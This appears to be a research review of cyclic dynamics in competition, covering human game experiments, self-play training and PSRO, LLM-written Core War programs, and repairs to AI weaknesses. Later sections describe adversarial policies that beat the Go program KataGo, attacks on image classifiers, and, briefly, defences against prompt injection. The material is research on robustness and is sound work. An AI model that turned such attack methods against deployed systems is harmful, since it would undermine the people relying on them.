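They also estimated that about 20% of the uncertainty about which decks people would play could be explained by the decks' popularity and win rates in the previous period. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had no records of individual players changing decks. They instead assumed that players favour popular and successful decks, and assuming a stronger preference produced a higher percentage.

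Other games pose the same difficulty. *Beyond the Meta* (2023) explains that the developers of League of Legends and Dota 2 keep changing the rules to balance the game and hold players' interest, and that researchers often study short periods to limit the effect of these changes. Those periods may be too short for players to complete a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues cite reports of cyclic behaviour in Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2, but a cycle among strategies doesn't show that players as a group move through it.

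### Rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory

Experimenters can keep the rules fixed. For *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), Wang, Xu and Zhou divided 360 students into groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, and a computer randomly paired its members in each round. A loss earned nothing, a tie earned 1 point, and a win earned 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, depending on the group. After each round, players saw only their own result and their opponent's move.

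On average the students played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which is close to the equilibrium. But the groups also tended to move from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to slightly too much scissors, and back to rock. Of the 59 groups that Wang and colleagues analysed, 48 cycled in this direction overall. On average, groups completed a cycle about every 32 rounds when a win paid 1.1 points and every 56 when it paid 100, although the link between payoff and speed was not statistically significant. The cycling was slightly faster in the second half of the session than in the first, so it wasn't dying out. Under the replicator equation, a large population should spiral in to the equal mixture when a win pays more than 2 points, but these groups kept cycling even when it paid 100.

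The students tended to repeat a move after winning with it. After a loss, if a win was worth at least 2 points, they were most likely to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent. Suppose rock is common. Paper players mostly win and stay with paper, while scissors players often lose to rock and switch to paper, so paper becomes more common. Wang and colleagues built a model from the measured rates of staying and switching that closely predicted how fast the groups cycled. When a win was worth 2 points, for example, it predicted 0.026 laps per round, and the groups averaged 0.027. The rates came from the same games, so this tests the explanation but does not show that the model could predict how fast new groups would cycle.

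A player who follows these habits can play each move a third of the time and still be predictable to anyone who remembers the last round. In the experiment, opponents changed every round, which made this weakness hard to exploit.

Earlier experiments had found little or no cycling. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) suspected that this was partly because of how people made their choices. In their experiment, groups of eight people played against their group's average for three minutes. Players could change their mixture at any moment, and a coloured map showed what every mixture would currently earn. Clear cycles appeared. They were largest in games where theory predicted that players would never settle, but they also continued in a game where theory predicted that players would settle. In one version, Cason and colleagues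 reversed which moves beat which, and the cycles reversed direction too.

When everyone instead chose at the same moment, 20 times in three minutes, there was no clear cycle in the game where theory predicted that play would settle. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this. It claims to correct two mathematical mistakes in the method of counting laps, and reports significant cycles in all the games with simultaneous choices. Wang and colleagues also found cycles when players chose simultaneously, which supports the comment's general point that such games can produce them.

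*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues, 2015) measured how far groups strayed from an equal mixture of moves. In each of 30 sessions, 12 students played 100 rounds, each against the other 11 at once. For each round, the study counted how many students would have to change moves to produce four of each. If everyone chose at random with equal probability, this count would average about 1.9, with 95% of session averages between 1.70 and 2.11. When a win was worth 1.1 points, nine of the ten sessions were above this range. When it was worth 2 or 4 points, 19 of 20 sessions were within it and the other was below.

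A group can slowly circle the equal mixture while staying at a normal distance from it, so this apparent settling doesn't rule out cycles. Hoffman and colleagues found signs of circling in sessions where students learned their own payoff and the group's average. At all three payoffs, more students tended to choose rock when more had chosen scissors in the round before, and the same pattern held for the other moves.

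### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

A tennis serve is a similar contest between two people. The server aims left or right, and the receiver has to guess which. Suppose the server wins the following share of points.

| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 55% | 75% |
| **Serve to the right** | 70% | 60% |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the receiver always expects left, the server will serve right. The receiver will then start expecting right, which makes serving left more attractive. At equilibrium, the receiver expects each side half the time and the server aims left a third of the time, so the server wins 65% of points on either side. If the receiver expected left 60% of the time, the server would win 63% of points on the left and 66% on the right, so the server should serve right more often.

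Researchers can therefore check two predictions of equilibrium play without knowing the numbers in the table. The server should win equally often on both sides, which depends on the receiver's mixture. The direction of each serve should also be unpredictable from earlier ones, which depends on the server.

*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) studied about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches. Unlike players in laboratory experiments, servers won about equally often on both sides, but they switched sides too often for their choices to be random. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* found that a broader set of matches passed the same tests. But it argued that the test of equal win rates might miss real differences, and that a significant number of top players may be following simple rules.

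Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, answered the concern about sample size with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 professional matches. Their test includes a random element, so they ran it many times and counted how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5% level. It never rejected them for men's first serves, but it did in about 45% of runs for women's first serves and 16% for women's second serves. It rejected them in every run on data from a classic laboratory experiment with students, which had only 5,250 decisions. Both male and female professionals were still somewhat predictable from one serve to the next.

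That predictability isn't necessarily a mistake. If repeating a serve to the same spot makes the server more accurate or the receiver better prepared, the payoffs depend on the previous serve, and so does the best mixture.

Gauriot and colleagues also summarise two studies of football penalty kicks, where kicker and goalkeeper face the same kind of guessing game. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) examined 459 kicks from the top French and Italian leagues. Kickers aimed for the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there, as equilibrium theory predicts. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, the researchers rejected equal scoring rates across directions for five at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about three. Palacios-Huerta (2003) used 1,417 kicks, focused on players who had taken or faced at least 30, and rejected equal scoring rates at the 5% level for only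 two of 22 kickers.

These results are consistent with equilibrium, but the tests are too weak to reliably detect modest departures from it. Suppose a kicker takes 30 penalties, half to each side, and has a true scoring rate of 80% on one side and 70% on the other. A test at the 5% level would miss the difference about nine times in ten. Kickers also face different goalkeepers, so one player's record combines many separate contests. The tennis evidence is much stronger because the same two players play dozens of points against each other in a few hours.

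### Poker and solvers

Poker players have long looked for opponents' habits, such as folding too often, and adjusted their play to profit from them. Suppose there is £100 in the pot and a player bets £100 on the last round, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand beats only the worthless one. At equilibrium, a third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half the time, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. If the opponent folds 70% of the time, each bluff earns an average of £40, and the bettor should bluff with every worthless hand. An opponent who notices will call every time. The bettor should then stop bluffing, after which the opponent should go back to folding.

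Serious players now also study with solvers, programs that calculate approximate equilibria. Many solvers have a simulated player learn by competing against itself, then use its average strategy instead of its latest one, which may still be cycling. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used a method of this kind to find a near-perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix bet sizes.

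Of the three causes of change in a metagame, discovery is closest to what happened in poker. In a two-player game, the older habit of bluffing or folding too much never becomes profitable against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't extend to tables with three or more players, where someone playing an equilibrium strategy can still lose money because of how the others play. Reading people is still profitable against weak opponents. How closely professionals follow the solvers is harder to measure than in tennis, because players who fold usually don't show their cards.

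### Stakes, experience and feedback

The laboratory experiments provide little evidence about large stakes. Wang and colleagues varied the payoff for a win almost a hundredfold, but they adjusted the exchange rate so that students could expect to earn about the same amount of money in every group. This changed the value of a win relative to a tie, not the overall stakes. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites an experiment in which changing the reward affected how often people repeated a winning move, but not how often they switched after losing. Some of the habits behind the cycles may therefore be hard to remove by paying people more.

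Tennis gives indirect evidence that it matters how much players lose by being predictable. Servers win 64% of points in the men's game and 58% in the women's, and men hit aces about twice as often. A man therefore loses more by giving away the direction of his serve, and is easier to exploit if he guesses badly when receiving. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that this gives men more reason to learn the equilibrium, or weeds out more of those who don't, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

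Experience seems to help too. Win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver was in the higher-ranked half of women, but clearly not when she was in the lower-ranked half. Higher-ranked men also served less predictably than lower-ranked men. It is doubtful whether this skill carries over to unfamiliar games. One study reported that professional footballers played equilibrium mixtures in abstract laboratory games, but another team couldn't replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data didn't support it either.

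The effect of feedback is less clear. Cason and colleagues asked whether their coloured map was crucial to the cycles, but they couldn't tell because all their groups used it. People can also fall into patterns when their opponent doesn't adapt. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, people played against a computer that used the equilibrium mixture. They tended to play rock too often and changed moves predictably after bad results, although no pattern of play could have improved their average.

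Opponents don't reliably exploit such patterns either. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) models data in which people failed to adapt to complex sequences in an opponent's moves. A tennis receiver sees a clear result after every serve and faces the same opponent for hours, so a simple bias on either side is likely to be noticed. Subtler patterns can go unnoticed, which may be why even the best servers remain slightly predictable.

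## What happens when agents are trained against each other?

A program that learns by self-play trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. In a game with a clear ranking of strategies, this makes the program steadily stronger. In a cyclic game, it can lose old skills as fast as it gains new ones and return to where it started. Developers can limit this cycling by keeping old agents as opponents, and experiments suggest that a large enough group of them works in most games people play.

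### Why self-play can go in circles

In the simplest kind of self-play, each round trains a new agent to beat the one from the previous round. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this relies on transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier agents.

Suppose each new agent beats its predecessor in 73% of games, a log-odds advantage of 1. In an Elo game these advantages add up, but in a disc game the advantage between any two agents depends on the angle between them. Let the agents lie on the edge of a disc where the largest possible advantage is 2, and let each round of training move the agent 30° clockwise.

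| Round | Win rate against predecessor | Win rate against original agent, Elo game | Win rate against original agent, disc game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| **3** | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| **6** | 73% | 99.8% | 50% |
| **9** | 73% | 99.99% | 12% |
| **12** | 73% | over 99.99% | 50% |

In the Elo game, agents keep improving for as long as there are stronger strategies to find. In the disc game, the round 9 agent loses heavily to the original agent, which earlier agents could beat, and the round 12 agent is identical to the original. Someone who watched only the latest match would see the same progress in both games.

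Training against one fixed opponent avoids the circling, but the agent soon stops learning. In an Elo game, increasing an agent's log-odds of winning by 1 raises its win rate against an equal opponent by 23 percentage points. Against an opponent that already loses 99.8% of games, the same increase adds less than 0.2 points, which is too little to guide learning. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the agent.

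Some very strong programs have trained only against the latest version of themselves. Li and colleagues list AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, among them. Its success fits the evidence that strong strategies in chess and Go can mostly be ranked from weaker to stronger.

### Training against past versions

A simple remedy is to train each new agent against all the earlier ones, which amounts to fictitious play with whole agents in place of single moves. This works because the cyclic part of a game cancels out over a varied enough set of opponents. If the past agents are spread evenly around the edge of the disc, any agent wins exactly half its games against them, because for every opponent it beats, another on the opposite side beats it by the same margin. If the game also has a ranked part, an agent can win more than half only by being stronger.

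A purely cyclic game has no strongest agent for training to find. The useful product of training is a group of agents from which a player can pick at random and, on average, at least break even against any opponent.

Training against the full history also takes a lot of computation. Each new agent has more opponents to face, and many of the early ones are too weak to be useful, so developers have often compromised. According to Li and colleagues, DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, trained against randomly chosen past versions, while OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, faced its latest version in 80% of games and random older ones in the rest.

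### Choosing opponents by equilibrium

In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced a more selective method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It keeps a population of agents and repeats four steps:

1. Play every agent against every other, and record the results in a payoff matrix.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of that matrix, treating each agent as a single move.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from the equilibrium mixture.
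4. Add the new agent to the population.

Here is the method applied to rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock.

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | All rock | Paper |
| **Rock, paper** | All paper | Scissors |
| **Rock, paper, scissors** | One third each | Nothing does better than break even |

Two additions are enough to reach the exact equilibrium, which the two fictitious players described earlier had only approached after 3,676 rounds, although a round of play takes far less computation than training an agent. The equilibrium mixture also gives no weight to weak agents that no longer matter, even if the population contains a hundred of them. In a ranked game, the mixture consists of the best agent alone, so the method becomes self-play.

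When the agents are neural networks, each new agent is only an approximate best reply to the existing population. The process can therefore stop either because no better reply exists or because training failed to find one.

Balduzzi and colleagues identify another weakness. Once some mixture of the population is an equilibrium of the whole game, no new agent can beat that mixture, so the population stops growing even if its members are poor at exploiting mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population might have three players who move at random nine times out of ten and otherwise play a favourite, which is rock for one, paper for another and scissors for the third. An equal mixture of the three is already an equilibrium, but against someone who always plays rock, the best of them earns only 0.1 a round on average, while always playing paper would earn 1.

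Their solution, called the rectified Nash response, trains each agent that the equilibrium uses only against the opponents it already beats or ties. The player who slightly favours paper trains against the one who slightly favours rock, and so plays more paper. The three players move apart until each is an effective specialist. Training them against the opponents they lose to would make them more alike, because the rock player would learn to play more scissors, the scissors player more paper and the paper player more rock.

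Balduzzi's group tested these methods on two games with a lot of cycling. In Blotto, players divided 10 coins among 3 areas, and in the other game they placed servers on a map to attract customers. The group gave every method the same amount of training and compared the resulting populations. The rectified method did best, followed by training against the equilibrium or against all past agents equally, and self-play did worst.

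Self-play did poorly partly because it discarded agents. When the researchers kept all of them as a population, that population slightly outperformed two of the other methods in Blotto and lost only to the rectified one. It still came last in the server game, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also left out the computation needed to play all the agents against one another, which self-play avoids. That computation grows with the square of the population: 100 agents make 4,950 pairs to test, and 1,000 make 499,500.

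Hu, Li and colleagues point out in *A-PSRO* (2023) that adding specialists does not guarantee progress towards equilibrium. They propose judging a mixture by its worst-case payoff and shifting it towards whichever pure strategy improves that payoff most. For example, a player who always plays paper can lose 1 point a round to scissors. Moving a tenth of the play to rock cuts the worst loss to 0.8, while moving it to scissors cuts it only to 0.9. They prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game, some small shift towards a pure strategy always helps unless the mixture is already an equilibrium. Finding that shift requires searching all the pure strategies, so the method suits games small enough for a computer to list them.

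Li and colleagues trained their xiangqi program, JiangJun, with a population of agents. Its training opponents were drawn from the population's equilibrium mixture, and the newest agent regularly replaced the one with the lowest probability in that mixture. JiangJun beat a standard AlphaZero-style program in 85% of games. They also trained an attacker against each program. The attackers won 8.41% of games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the standard program, which they take as evidence that JiangJun is closer to optimal play. However, an attacker could break even by copying its target. Unless most of the other games were draws, these attackers did worse than a copy would, so their win rates are weak evidence of how exploitable either program is.

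AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, trained a population of agents on a much larger scale. Its training league included agents that learned to beat mixtures of earlier ones, and exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in other agents rather than to be strong all round. Czarnecki and colleagues report that cycles began to appear in the league's results as exploiters joined it. They see the exploiters as a way to cover the different styles of play at a given level of strength, so that later agents have to improve to beat them all.

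### How large the population has to be

Czarnecki and colleagues also studied how many opponents agents need to train against to escape a cycle. In their model of training, each new agent is the weakest available strategy that beats the current population on average, and it replaces the oldest member. Suppose a fourth strategy beats rock, paper and scissors. A population of one still goes from rock to paper to scissors and back, because the fourth strategy always qualifies but is never the weakest that does. With a population of two, such as rock and paper, scissors only breaks even, so only the fourth strategy qualifies and the cycle ends.

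They prove a general version for layered games, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. If each new agent must beat the whole population, a population as large as the widest layer is enough to reach the top. Real games are not layered this neatly, but a similar result holds for Nash clusters. Since a cluster as a whole at least breaks even against those below it, an agent that beats every member of a cluster must come from a higher one.

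Training that starts at a higher skill level needs fewer opponents, because the spinning top narrows towards the top. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that this is one reason it helps to start with agents that imitate human play or search many moves ahead. They also admit that developers have no simple way to measure how wide a real game is.

The test used the same sampled agents that had been sorted into clusters. Each run started with the weakest agents and followed the replacement rule above. In all the games people play, small populations cycled. Larger ones became stronger before they too got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which varied by game, populations reached the best agents in almost all of these games. No population size prevented cycling in a disc game of 1,000 random strategies, while a single agent was enough in an Elo game.

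These experiments involve no learning, since each new agent comes from a fixed list. The critical sizes therefore depend on which agents the researchers sampled, and a neural network in training may find a strategy that nobody sampled. However, always choosing the weakest qualifying agent is pessimistic, so real training might escape a cycle sooner.

Populations can still be useful in games like the disc game. Three agents spaced evenly around the disc contain an equilibrium mixture, and PSRO would keep those agents once it found them. The replacement rule instead keeps discarding old agents in search of a better one, even though no agent on the disc is best.

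Sanjaya and colleagues repeated the experiment with their tables of human chess results and found that training converged with a population of 50 or more, about the size of their largest Nash clusters. They note that the size of the largest cluster doesn't exactly determine the population needed, because a population that covers one cluster is sure to produce an agent from a higher one but may not cover the higher cluster too.

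If many of the cycles among the rating bands are noise, a population of 50 may simply have been large enough to average out random errors in the table. In that case, the result would not show how many styles of chess an agent needs to practise against.

### Competitors written by a language model

Language models can now write the competitors as computer programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and each tries to make the others crash. Some scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them, some copy themselves throughout memory, and some search for an enemy before attacking. Because code and data share the same memory, programs can rewrite each other and themselves.

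Kumar and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to alter warriors, and simulated battles to select the better ones. The model received the rules, a warrior's code and an instruction to improve it, but no battle results, so improvement came from selection rather than foresight about opponents. The researchers grouped warriors by how many processes they launched and how much memory they used, and kept the best of each kind. When they kept only one warrior overall, the results were worse, especially in later rounds.

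Kumar and colleagues began by evolving a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human programs and beat or tied 96.3%, but on average a single warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. They conclude that each warrior was a specialist, adapted too closely to its opponent. The gap between 96.3% and 27.9% doesn't by itself show that the warriors form cycles, because in a perfectly ranked game the strongest warrior could account for the whole 96.3% while weaker ones pulled the average down.

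In the main experiment, the opponents changed from round to round. Each of 96 runs started from a different human-written program. In the first round, the model evolved a warrior to beat that program, and in each later round it evolved a new one to beat the earlier champions together in a single battle. The researchers varied the number of past champions from only the latest to as many as ten.

At every history length, later champions did better on average against 317 human programs than earlier ones. One warrior beat 80.1% of them and beat or tied 84.5%. By this measure the competition was closer to an arms race than to the Red Queen's running in place, although the human programs didn't adapt in return.

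Kumar and colleagues then counted cycles, meaning trios of champions in which each beat one of the others. Lengthening the history from one to ten cut the number of cycles by 77%, as the argument about cancelling would predict. Each result averaged 20 simulated battles with random starting positions, so some of the cycles at either length may be due to chance in close matches.

The champions of different runs also became more alike in behaviour over the rounds, while the variation in their code stayed about the same. The researchers described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human programs, and its code by a numerical summary of the text. The trend towards similar behaviour was weak and did not appear in every run. At the fitted rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

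Some of this convergence follows from the warriors getting stronger. Two warriors that each beat a random half of the human programs would get different results against about half of them. If each beat a random 85%, they would differ on only about a quarter. Strong warriors therefore have similar records even if they have nothing else in common. To separate the two effects, one could compare the observed variation with the variation among unrelated programs of equal strength.

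Each run also settled down as it went on. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this because a new champion makes up half of the opponents in the second round but only 10% in the tenth, so the task changes less each round.

Kumar and colleagues credit *Foundation Model Self-Play*, by Aaron Dharna, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune (2025), as the first to have language models write agents that compete with one another. Its agents played a pursuit game and a game of red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Yoram Bachrach and colleagues (2025) had language models write draughts players within PSRO. Researchers have also used self-play to train language models themselves and, in 2025, to train policies for self-driving cars.

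### Does this kind of convergence make agents coherent?

The Core War warriors converged in their results, but the experiment could not have made their goals converge. The researchers scored every warrior by the same rule, which rewarded it for surviving and outlasting the others. Warriors also never choose among outcomes or trade one thing for another, so the experiment can't show whether competition removes cyclic preferences.

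There is limited evidence that selecting agents on results can make them perform alike without giving them similar decision procedures. The evidence is limited because the summary of the code reflects how a program is written, and two programs with very different text could still use the same tactic.

The wasted effort in self-play resembles a money pump, but the loss falls on the developer. In the disc game above, twelve rounds of training use up computing time and return the original agent. The developer may have had one coherent goal throughout, a strong agent, and wasted that time by using "beats the latest version" as a substitute for it. Successive winners can form a cycle under that test, but not under a test of average performance against a fixed group, because, as Klimenko proved, such averages always put the options in order.

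Training against a long history brings the test closer to this, since each new opponent changes the group only slightly. The reduction in cycles thus depends on the researchers keeping a complete record of past champions and making every newcomer face them all. Rivals outside a laboratory may abandon old strategies or go out of business, and then nothing penalises an agent for losing the ability to beat them. Such competition is closer to the version of the experiment in which warriors faced only the latest champion, where cycles were more than four times as common.

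## Does repairing one weakness open another?

Repairing a weakness sometimes opens another, but many of the weaknesses researchers find after a repair probably existed before it. In Go, the best-studied case, new attackers kept beating repaired programs, mostly through the same kind of flaw that the developers had tried to remove. Image classifiers provide clearer evidence that strengthening one kind of protection can weaken another.

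### How to tell an old weakness from a new one

Suppose an attacker beats an agent, and the developers retrain the agent until it beats the attacker. If nobody can then find another attacker that beats it, the repair may have done no harm. If somebody does find one, the agent may have had this weakness all along, or the repair may have created it, for example by teaching the agent a habit that only makes sense against the first attacker. Playing the new attacker against the unrepaired agent helps to tell which.

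| | Old attacker against repaired agent | New attacker against repaired agent | New attacker against unrepaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Costless repair** | Loses | Loses | Either |
| **Older weakness** | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| **Repair-induced weakness** | Loses | Wins | Loses |

A repair leads to a cycle only if it creates the new weakness. In that case, the new attacker beats the repaired agent, the repaired agent beats the old attacker, the old attacker beats the unrepaired agent, and the unrepaired agent beats the new attacker. If the weakness existed before the repair, the new attacker also beats the unrepaired agent. The four can then be ranked from strongest to weakest as new attacker, repaired agent, old attacker and unrepaired agent, provided the repaired agent also beats the unrepaired one.

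A full experiment would play every version of the agent against every attacker, and the versions against each other. An attacker can adapt so closely to the repaired agent's habits that it fails against the unrepaired agent even though both have the same flaw. To check for this, researchers could put the unrepaired agent directly into the positions the attacker creates, or train a new attacker against it. They can never fully prove that a repair opened no new weakness, because exploitability depends on the best possible opponent and a longer search might find a stronger attacker.

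### The Go attacker that amateurs can beat

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but they learned only from their own moves, which taught them to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

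The first attacker used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this repaired version. Against the unrepaired version, the repaired one won 456 of 1,000 games without look-ahead and 461 of 1,000 with it, so the repair weakened KataGo's ordinary play little, if at all.

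More training produced a second attacker, which lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the repaired program and 97.3% against the unrepaired one. By the test above, this was an older weakness that the first repair did not cause.

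In these games KataGo used 4,096 visits a move (a measure of how far it searches ahead), which makes it much stronger than the best humans. Even with 10 million visits, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Amateurs beat the attacker easily because they can capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. These results form the three-way cycle described earlier, which exists without any repair.

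The weakness also appears in other superhuman Go programs. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server.

### Repairs that stop old attackers but not new ones

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tracked the results in later networks. In the table, the earlier attacker is Wang's original for the 2023 networks. For the 2024 network, it is the attacker that beat the December 2023 network. The last column gives results against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

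| KataGo network | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **June 2022, before the repair** | – | 97% |
| **May 2023** | 0% | 47% |
| **December 2023** | 0% | 65% |
| **May 2024** | 3% | 75% |

KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had practised against, but further training produced another attacker that won with a ring of a slightly different shape. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network also beat earlier networks of the same design. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the attacker trained specifically for that network won 27%. This again suggests an older weakness that each repair only partly removed.

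Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive repair, starting from the June 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest attacker in 18% of its games, then trained the attacker against the improved program. Programs generally beat attackers from all earlier rounds, and attackers beat programs from all earlier rounds. This pattern looks more like an arms race than a cycle. The programs' training data still included games from every round, which helps explain why they could still beat earlier attackers. The attackers' data did not, so their success against older programs suggests they were exploiting one underlying flaw.

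The final attacker won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two attackers trained separately won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the repair made the program harder to beat. Attacking took 18 times as much computation as defending.

A third defence replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker, even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, and suggest that training against a population of opponents might work better.

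### Did any of the Go repairs create a weakness?

The nine-round repair made the program somewhat worse at ordinary Go, which the attackers' results do not show. The final program lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired June 2022 network. It beat the original ring attacker almost every time, and that attacker beat the unrepaired network 97% of the time, so the repair created a cycle among the three. The new weakness is mild, and the program was still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues had accepted the risk of weaker ordinary play by devoting so many games to the attacker.

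The other candidate is an attack that works without a ring. The attacker induces KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it could normally capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but none against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits.

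This weakness seems more likely to be older than the repair, although by the simple test the repair created it. KataGo's developer examined older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, which suggests that the attacker was merely too specialised to beat them. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the repair from that of the December 2023 network's different design, which KataGo's team adopted only after the repairs had begun. Training a fresh attacker to use this trick against the June 2022 network would be a better test.

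These results cover networks up to May 2024. KataGo's team had just begun releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test, so their results do not show whether later training removed the flaw. A complete repair is possible in principle, since a perfect strategy for Go exists and even amateurs can avoid the ring. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find attacks more efficiently.

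### When a trade-off is unavoidable

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture with changes a person would hardly notice. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether a classifier can resist several kinds of change at once. One kind, a spread attack, changes every pixel by a tiny amount. Another, a concentrated attack, has a limit on the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot.

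It can be proved that, in a simple statistical model, no classifier can resist both an attacker who spreads small changes across every feature and one who concentrates larger changes on a few. For example, suppose each item belongs to a plus class or a minus class and has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number that averages 0.02 for plus items and −0.02 for minus items, with a standard deviation of 1. The spread attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04, and the concentrated attacker can change the features by up to 2 in total.

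| Classifier uses | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under spread attack | Accuracy under concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong feature only** | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| **Sum of the weak features** | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The concentrated attacker can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak features, which averages 200 for plus items, by only 2. The spread attacker barely affects the strong feature, but can shift the sum by 400.

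A more sophisticated classifier has the same problem. Suppose the spread attacker lowers every weak feature of a plus item by 0.04. The weak features then have the same distribution as a minus item's, while the strong feature is still usually +1. The concentrated attacker can produce exactly the same distribution by reversing the strong feature of a minus item. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so any label it gives is wrong for one of them. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, no better than giving every item the same label.

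In this model, a developer who switches from the weak features to the strong one stops the spread attack but makes the classifier vulnerable to the concentrated attack, which the original classifier resisted. Switching back reverses the result. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for spread attacks paired with small rotations and shifts of the picture. They caution that their model is much simpler than real data, so their result does not prove that real classifiers face the same limit.

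### Trade-offs in real pictures

Their experiments on real pictures found a smaller trade-off. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

| Classifier trained against | Average accuracy over the two attacks | Accuracy when the attacker can use either |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither attack** | 0% | 0% |
| **Spread attack** | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| **Concentrated attack** | 60.0% | 53.1% |
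| **Both attacks** | 64.1% | 61.1% |

The undefended classifier already failed against every attack, so training it against one attack did not create new weaknesses to the others. Training against the concentrated attack even raised accuracy against the spread attack from 0% to 53.4%. However, replacing the classifier trained against concentrated attacks with the one trained against spread attacks would raise accuracy on spread attacks to 71% but cut accuracy on concentrated attacks from 66% to about 19%.

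Training against both avoided most of this loss. Without a trade-off, a single classifier could have reached 66.2% in the last column, so defending against both lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A classifier trained against spread attacks and rotations got 65.7% right when the attacker had to choose one, but only 56% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Tramèr and Boneh also cite earlier experiments in which real resistance to one kind of change increased vulnerability to another.

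A weak attack can make a repair look better than it is. A classifier of handwritten digits, trained against three kinds of change to the images, appeared to resist them, but its accuracy fell to 52% under another type of attack. The training attacks followed the slope of the classifier's error to find harmful changes, and the classifier learned to flatten that slope without becoming much harder to fool. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that some of Tramèr and Boneh's other accuracy figures might also fall if the attacks were restarted from several random points, although Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on the photographs.

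### Attacks on the defence itself

*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, says that each defence has prompted a new attack because attackers need only one undefended route. If so, many of the weaknesses were older than the defences, and this pattern doesn't show that the strategies form a cycle. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences for language models reduced adaptive attackers' success without ending it, and often made the models somewhat less useful.

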